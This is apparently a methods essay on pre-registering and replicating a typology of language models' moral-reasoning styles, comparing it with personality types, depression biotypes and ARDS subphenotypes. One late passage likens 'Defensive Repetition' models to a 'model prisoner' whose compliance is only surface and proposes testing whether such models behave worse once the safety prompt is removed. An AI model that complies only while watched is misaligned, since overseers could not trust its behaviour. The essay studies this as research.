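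It also helps to decide in advance what a failure would mean. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which examines whether a model's compressed memories preserve how certain a claim was, registered separate rules for the direction and size of the effect. If a test of direction wasn't significant, the headline claim would become "not shown". If the average effect fell outside 8 to 25 percentage points, the prediction about size would fail. The effect was 15.6 points, and both predictions succeeded.

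Researchers can use the table below as a template, filling in the first three columns and the consequence of each possible verdict before the run. The first four rows use Fukui's predictions, and the last shows an entry for a study that hasn't started.

| Prediction | Date and record | Rule | Result | Verdict | Consequence for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini has the lowest DD | 7 March 2026, private file | None recorded | 7.9 in Japanese, 4.0 in English; Llama 9.4 and 9.2 | Inconclusive in Japanese, supported in English | None for the typology, because low DD is part of the type's definition |
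| Llama has the highest VCAD | 7 March 2026, private file | None recorded | Ahead of Sonnet by 0.027 in Japanese, behind by 0.012 in English | Inconclusive | VCAD doesn't separate Defensive Repetition from Principled Consistency |
| Sonnet's Dissociation Index varies little under the virtue instruction | 7 March 2026, private file | None recorded; needs a margin | 0.28 and 0.42 standard deviations below control | Inconclusive | No claim yet that Sonnet is either stable or sensitive; repeat with more runs |
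| Echoing predicts DD, VCAD and ORI | 7 March 2026, private file | None recorded; needs a minimum correlation | −0.161, 0.256 and 0.056 across 24 combinations | Inconclusive | No claim yet that echoing and deliberation are unrelated |
| The next Principled Consistency model scores more than 0.7 higher on the Dissociation Index with reasons than with virtue language | Date of the public registration | As registered, with a 90% interval in each language | Blank until the run | Blank until the run | Supported: test another model. Failed: stop attributing this response to the type. Inconclusive: no change |

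## What a replication must show before a typology is trusted

A typology that passes every check on the data it was built from still needs a replication. Rerunning the same four models under the same prompts is easy, but it rules out little except chance. Finding the same types among models from other developers would be far more convincing.

### Kinds of replication, from weakest to strongest

The last column of the table assumes that a replication also includes the changes in the rows above it.

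| What changes | What a success rules out | What could still explain the types |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same models | Luck in the sampling of replies | The scenario, the keywords or these particular models |
| New scenarios | Quirks of one script | The keywords or these models |
| New measurement | Quirks of the keyword lists | These models |
| New versions of the models | Quirks of one release | The developers' habits |
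| New model families | Habits of the original developers | Choices the researchers made without noticing |
| An independent team | Those choices | Assumptions that both teams share |

Fukui has taken the first step for one model and one instruction by rerunning the virtue instruction on Llama months after the first batch. The Dissociation Index differed between batches by 0.17 standard deviations in Japanese and 0.23 in English, and Fukui concluded that nothing had drifted. But with about 25 runs in each batch, the 95% intervals extend roughly 0.55 standard deviations either side of those figures, so a drift of half a standard deviation is still possible. The comparison also leaves out the three metrics that define the types.

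A new scenario could lead to very different classifications. A model trained to avoid sexual topics may look like a filter when a script calls for sexual disclosures, but deliberate at length about a colleague who wants to hide a faulty brake.

For a new measurement, people could label a sample of transcripts without knowing which model wrote them. A language model could then label the rest, if it agrees with the people about as well as they agree with each other. Fukui's keyword counts show why this is worth doing. Fukui used keyword lists to count how often agents refer to each other's inner states, with words such as "worried" and "afraid". Such references made up 23.9% of Llama's mentions of other agents in Japanese but 1.4% in English. Either Llama describes other agents very differently in the two languages or the two keyword lists aren't equivalent, and someone would have to read the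 transcripts to find out.

An independent team adds most when it also tests new model families. If it only reruns the original code on the original models, it will learn less than the original researcher would by testing a dozen new models.

Working through the table in order makes sense because a replication that changes several things at once is strong evidence if it succeeds but hard to interpret if it fails (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*). Psychiatrists often have to change several things because they can't easily recruit the same kind of patients twice. Researchers who study language models can usually change one thing at a time.

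### What the types have to do

Whatever a replication changes, the types should meet five requirements:

1. Researchers find the same number of types without fixing it beforehand, using a method that could also have found only one group.
2. Independent methods put the same models in the same types.
3. There are gaps between the types, with few models in between.
4. The types predict something that nobody used to build them.
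5. They predict it better than the underlying scores do.

For the second requirement, the percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two teams sort 12 models into four types and agree on nine. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of models on which the teams agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each team assigns three models to each type, *p*ₑ is 0.25 and kappa is 0.67. If each team assigns nine models to one type and one to each of the others, *p*ₑ is 0.58 and kappa drops to 0.40, even though the teams still agree on nine models.

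Kappa requires both teams to use the same named types. When an algorithm returns groups without names, researchers can use the adjusted Rand index instead. It measures how often the two sortings agree on whether to put a pair of models together or apart, rescaled so that random sortings average 0 and identical ones score 1. It can't assess Fukui's typology because each of the four models has its own type, so no pair is ever together and the formula divides zero by zero.

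Gaps between types are hard to find. If two types are equally common and their scores are bell-shaped with the same spread, the combined scores dip in the middle only when the two averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Types closer than that could be real and still look like a continuum. Even when there is a dip, a dozen models would be too few to show it.

The fifth requirement, which researchers skip most often, is to show that the types predict the outcome better than the score used to define them. If an outcome rises steadily with an evenly spread score, dividing the models into two types at the midpoint loses a quarter of the variation that the score could predict. Types do better only when the outcome changes abruptly at the boundary.

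### The Artificial Hivemind

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that language models give such similar answers that they form an "Artificial Hivemind", which they considered a long-term threat to human creativity. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the answers in two dimensions. They reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The same requirements apply to these clusters, although they group answers rather than models.

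In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) re-evaluated the claim. They collected 9,000 new answers from 15 mostly newer models on 12 topics they had chosen beforehand. Like Jiang and colleagues, they converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A two-dimensional plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in these embeddings, so it could easily hide clusters. They therefore applied three clustering methods to many more dimensions and let each method determine the number of clusters.

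They also tested 2,150 answers about time that Jiang and colleagues shared. The answers came from 43 models in the original project, though not from the exact set of 25 used in the plot.

| Method | Clusters in the new answers, by topic | Clusters in the original project's answers about time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 22–41 | 42 |
| Density-based | 6–17 | 5 |
| Graph-based | 4–23 | 4 |

None of the methods found two clusters at these settings, but they disagreed on the number. The counts also depended on sample size. When Schaeffer and colleagues cut the original project's answers to 750, to match their own sample, the density-based method found two or three clusters and the graph-based method found one to three. The cluster counts alone are therefore weak evidence against the original claim.

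The better evidence came from the content of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, record what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 new answers about time, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, and some used several metaphors. In the original project's answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving, which wasn't the second most common idea. So there was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

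The researchers labelled only 15 answers by hand. A second copy of Claude, which was given the text but not the first copy's labels, agreed with the first on 198 of 200 sampled answers about whether a river was present. Two copies of the same model could make the same mistake, although it is easy to tell whether an answer includes a river.

The similarity score replicated, although the two clusters didn't. Jiang and colleagues had reported that a model's answers to the same prompt typically had an average similarity above 0.8, where identical answers score 1. Schaeffer and colleagues got 0.805 with newer models. They also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8, so a high score doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But the original project's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs did, so some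 of the convergence seems real.

The number of clusters affects what developers should do. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if models had only two ideas, adding a third would require new training, but if models already have rare ideas, rewording a prompt may be enough to bring them out. This argument needs some caution because many of the rare metaphors came from five models that tended to answer with a list.

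### Four personality types

Psychologists have far more people to study than AI researchers have models, and they still disagree about personality types. Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018), in *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, analysed questionnaire scores on five traits from more than 1.5 million people. Northwestern University's *Personality types are real after all* (2018) lists the types as average, reserved, self-centered and role model.

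According to Northwestern University's *What's Your Type?*, the team first got 16 types from standard clustering. William Revelle, a co-author who had believed there were no types, thought 16 was ridiculous and challenged the others to refine the analysis. They devised a method that starts with many clusters and discards those that fail certain checks, and the same four groups survived in all four datasets. Revelle's objection probably improved the work, but the researchers changed their method after seeing a result they disliked.

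Plots of the scores showed no obvious clusters apart from a peak in the middle. The types are regions of the five-dimensional space where people are more common than in randomised data. Near the reserved type, for example, there were up to 75% more people than expected.

In 2019, Freudenstein and colleagues objected that only 42% of people fit exactly one of the four types and that other datasets produced more than four meaningful clusters. They advised practitioners to keep using ordinary trait scores, according to Ulm University's *New matters arising in Nature Human Behaviour*. Ones and Wiernik, in *On “New” Personality Types*, also saw no compelling evidence against the consensus that personality consists of continuous dimensions.

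Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019), in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive*, accepted the 42% figure but said they had never meant to give everyone a type. They attributed the extra clusters to questionnaires with fewer items, and pointed out that they had claimed only "at least four" types. They suggested a stricter rule for how close a person must be to a type's centre. Under one version, 98% of those who belong to a type belong to only one, but just 5% of people belong to any. They agreed that practitioners shouldn't use the types yet.

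The four personality types that Gerlach and colleagues found recurred across large datasets, which is an achievement. But if 95% of people belong to no type, the types are more like crowded regions of trait space than kinds of people. A typology of language models can't yet be defended even as a set of crowded regions, because Gerlach and colleagues found their resolution limited with over 100,000 people, and there are far fewer independent models than that.

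### Biotypes of depression

In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported four "biotypes" of depression, which they derived from the brain scans and symptoms of 220 patients and checked on another 92. The biotypes also predicted which patients would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

Dinga and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure with 187 patients who had depression, anxiety or both:

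1. They started with about 37,700 measures of how strongly activity in different brain regions was related, and kept the 150 that best matched the patients' symptoms.
2. They looked for a weighted combination of those 150 that correlated as strongly as possible with a weighted combination of 17 symptoms, and then for a second such pair.
3. They clustered the patients by their scores on the two brain combinations.

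The two correlations between brain measures and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97. But when Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms among the patients and repeated the first two steps, they often got correlations just as high (*p* = 0.64 and 0.99). In patients left out of those steps, the correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07. With 150 brain measures and 187 patients, the procedure could produce near-perfect correlations even if the brain measures and symptoms were unrelated.

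Three clusters fit best, compared with four in the original study. Data simulated from a single normal distribution often produced clusters just as distinct (*p* = 0.45 on one index and 0.19 on another). Removing one patient was enough to make the results unstable.

This doesn't show that the original biotypes were false. Drysdale and colleagues studied people in an active episode of depression that had resisted treatment, whereas 18% of the patients in the replication were in remission. The two studies also used different symptom questionnaires. In the original study, the 92 extra patients had symptom profiles like those of the first 220, which is hard to explain if the brain measures had nothing to do with symptoms. But Drysdale and colleagues didn't test whether four clusters described their patients better than a continuum did.

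Researchers still haven't agreed on how many subtypes of depression there are. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* lists studies that found two, three and four. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* found three in each of two datasets. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* used brain circuits chosen on theoretical grounds and found six subtypes, which differed in symptoms, test performance and response to treatment. The studies used different methods and patients, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't replicate a single typology either.

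Dinga and colleagues also explain why types can predict less accurately than scores. Suppose 80% of patients in one biotype respond to a treatment and 20% in the next. A slight change in a patient's brain score that crosses the boundary would lower the forecast from 80% to 20%. If the real chance of responding varies smoothly with the scores, a forecast based on the scores will be more accurate, even if the biotypes are distinct.

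### Two forms of respiratory distress

A good example of a successful typology comes from intensive care. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflammation makes fluid leak into the lungs and the patient can't get enough oxygen. In 2014, Calfee and colleagues analysed two clinical trials, ARMA and ALVEOLI, with latent class analysis. This method assumes that each patient belongs to one of a few hidden groups, and estimates which one from blood tests and other measurements. Two groups fit the data best. Patients in the "hyperinflammatory" group had more inflammation and were more often in shock than those in the "hypoinflammatory" group. Famous and colleagues later found two groups again among 1,000 patients in a third trial, FACTT.

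*Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* gives the death rates for the first two trials, and *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS* gives those for the third.

| Trial | Died within 90 days, hypoinflammatory | Died within 90 days, hyperinflammatory |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA | 23% | 44% |
| ALVEOLI | 19% | 51% |
| FACTT | 22% | 45% |

Researchers had found the two groups in five clinical trials, but trials exclude many of the sickest patients. Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts*, therefore looked for the groups in less selected patients from two hospital studies, one with 624 patients and the other with 335. They analysed each study separately, compared different numbers of groups, and did not use deaths to form the groups. Two groups fit best in both studies, and patients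 in the hyperinflammatory group were again much more likely to die.

The researchers then sorted the same patients with a simple formula from the earlier trials, based on three or four measurements. Given one random patient from each group, the formula would rank the hyperinflammatory patient higher about 93% of the time. This agreement is strong, but the formula uses some of the same measurements as the new groups. Calfee was also a co-author, so the replication wasn't fully independent.

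A different study, *Identification of distinct clinical phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome*, used only routine clinical data and found three groups instead of two. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that sorting patients by lung measurements didn't match sorting them by blood tests. The types therefore depend on what researchers measure. They also aren't entirely fixed. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes* (Shao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that some patients move from the hyperinflammatory group to the other as they recover.

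*ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* argues that the original findings were neither specific to ARDS nor new, because doctors already knew that sicker patients are more likely to die. If a plain severity score predicted deaths equally well, the two types would add little.

A better reason to keep the types would be that the groups respond differently to treatment, and there is some evidence that they do. Pensier and Lorne (2026), in *Inflammatory Subphenotypes for Fluid Management in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, note that the two groups in FACTT responded in opposite directions to more versus less fluid. They don't think doctors should choose an individual patient's fluids on that basis. *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports that the groups responded differently to one statin, simvastatin, but not to another, rosuvastatin.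 *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* says that such differences still need prospective confirmation. Twelve years after the first study, the two types have recurred often and predict who will die, but it isn't clear that doctors should treat them differently.

### A replication with 12 new models

A replication of Fukui's typology could start by predicting the type of each of 12 new models. The prediction can't come from the three metrics, since they define the types. The developer's name is one alternative, because Fukui suggests that the types may reflect developers' different approaches to alignment. But that would cover only four developers, and a success could just mean that each has a house style. A different scenario is a better basis:

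1. Register the study under the next-model protocol, with a rule for choosing 12 models that aren't out yet. Fix the cut-offs by rescoring Fukui's saved transcripts with a human-checked classifier.
2. Run each model in a scenario with no sexual content, such as an engineering team under pressure to hide a fault. Have readers who don't know the models' names assign each one a type from written descriptions.
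3. Register the 12 types publicly.
4. Have a second team run the models in Fukui's scenario, score the transcripts with the classifier, and assign types by the registered cut-offs.
5. Count the matches. A model that fits none of the four types counts as a miss.

If guessing is right one time in four, the chance of at least *m* correct predictions is

P(*X* ≥ *m*) = Σ C(12, *k*) (1/4)^*k* (3/4)^(12−*k*), summed from *k* = *m* to 12

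The probability of getting at least six of the 12 correct by chance is 0.054, and for at least seven it is 0.014, so seven are needed at the usual 5% level. If the readers' method were right 70% of the time, it would get at least seven correct 88% of the time and five or fewer only 4% of the time. A sensible rule would therefore be to count seven or more as support, six as inconclusive and five or fewer as a failure. Seven correct would still leave the method's accuracy very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 32% to 81%.

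The one-in-four chance assumes that the types are about equally common. If half of all new models were Principled Consistency, someone who predicted that type every time would get seven or more of the 12 right 39% of the time, and the threshold would have to rise to ten. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the 12 registered types among the models many times and counting how often the shuffled list scores at least as well as the real one. A list that names one type 12 times can't pass this test, because shuffling doesn't change it.

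Models from one developer share training data, methods and often a style, so they aren't independent cases. In the extreme case, all of a developer's models have the same type and the researcher predicts the same type for all of them. The table shows how likely a guesser would then be to reach seven by chance.

| The 12 models | Chance of at least seven correct by luck |
|---|---|
| One from each of 12 developers | 0.014 |
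| Two from each of 6 | 0.038 |
| Three from each of 4 | 0.051 |
| Six from each of 2 | 0.063 |
| All 12 from one | 0.25 |

One model per developer is best, and two is tolerable. Even models from different developers can be related, if one learned from another's output.

Providers can also withdraw models before anyone retests them. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to check a small difference in the wording of their prompt, but providers had already withdrawn two of their 15 models. Fukui's typology is especially vulnerable because two of its types have only one known member each, GPT-4o mini and Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw. Anyone can keep a copy of Llama or Qwen. A replication should include many models with public weights and save every transcript, so that other researchers can at least try new measurements on the old output.

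Finding the same types in two scenarios would still not show that the types are useful. A model that writes long, careful replies in one scenario will probably do so in another, and the scores could show that without the types. The 12 models should therefore also be tested on an outcome that was not used to define the types.

Fukui, a psychiatrist who has worked with sexual offenders, compares Defensive Repetition to the "model prisoner" who recites the right answers without changing, and Output Filter to denial. Clinicians treat that kind of compliance as a warning sign. If the comparison holds, models of these two types should behave worst once the safety prompt is removed. The researcher could test this prediction by removing the prompt and recording how often each model's agents agree to expel someone into the cold.

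The researcher would then compare two forecasts of that rate, one using the average for the model's type and the other using a linear formula based on the three scores. Each has four numbers to estimate, so neither has an advantage in flexibility. The researcher would fit both to 11 models, predict the rate for the twelfth, and repeat this until each model has been left out once. This works only for types with at least two members, and with 12 models it could detect only a large difference in accuracy.

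### Merging, revising and retiring types

The researcher should decide before the replication which results would change the typology. Critical Internalization and Principled Consistency are the obvious pair to merge, since their definitions differ only in the level of consistency, and Qwen and Sonnet have similar consistency scores in English. The two types should be merged if independent methods can't reliably tell their members apart, or if an equivalence test shows that the types hardly differ on the new outcome. With three types, a guesser would be right one time in three, so a new set of 12 models would need eight correct predictions instead of seven. Rescoring the first 12 models would test the merged types on the same data that led to the merger.

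The typology needs revision if new models repeatedly show a profile it doesn't include, such as deep deliberation with low consistency, if its types hold up in only one language, or if analyses that leave the number of types open repeatedly produce three or five. The revised typology is exploratory again, however well the first one did, and needs its own test on new models.

Researchers should drop the types if the scores predict new outcomes at least as well as the types do, or if models in good-sized samples repeatedly appear to fall along a continuum. Deliberation Depth could still be worth measuring, just as Dinga and colleagues think the brain scores behind the depression biotypes may be useful without the biotypes.

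Researchers should not retire a typology because a replication was inconclusive, or because it failed once in a study that changed the scenario, the measurement and the models together. They should go back to the last version that worked and change one thing at a time. For example, if the types disappear when researchers replace only the keyword lists, the lists probably created them, and there is no need to test more models.
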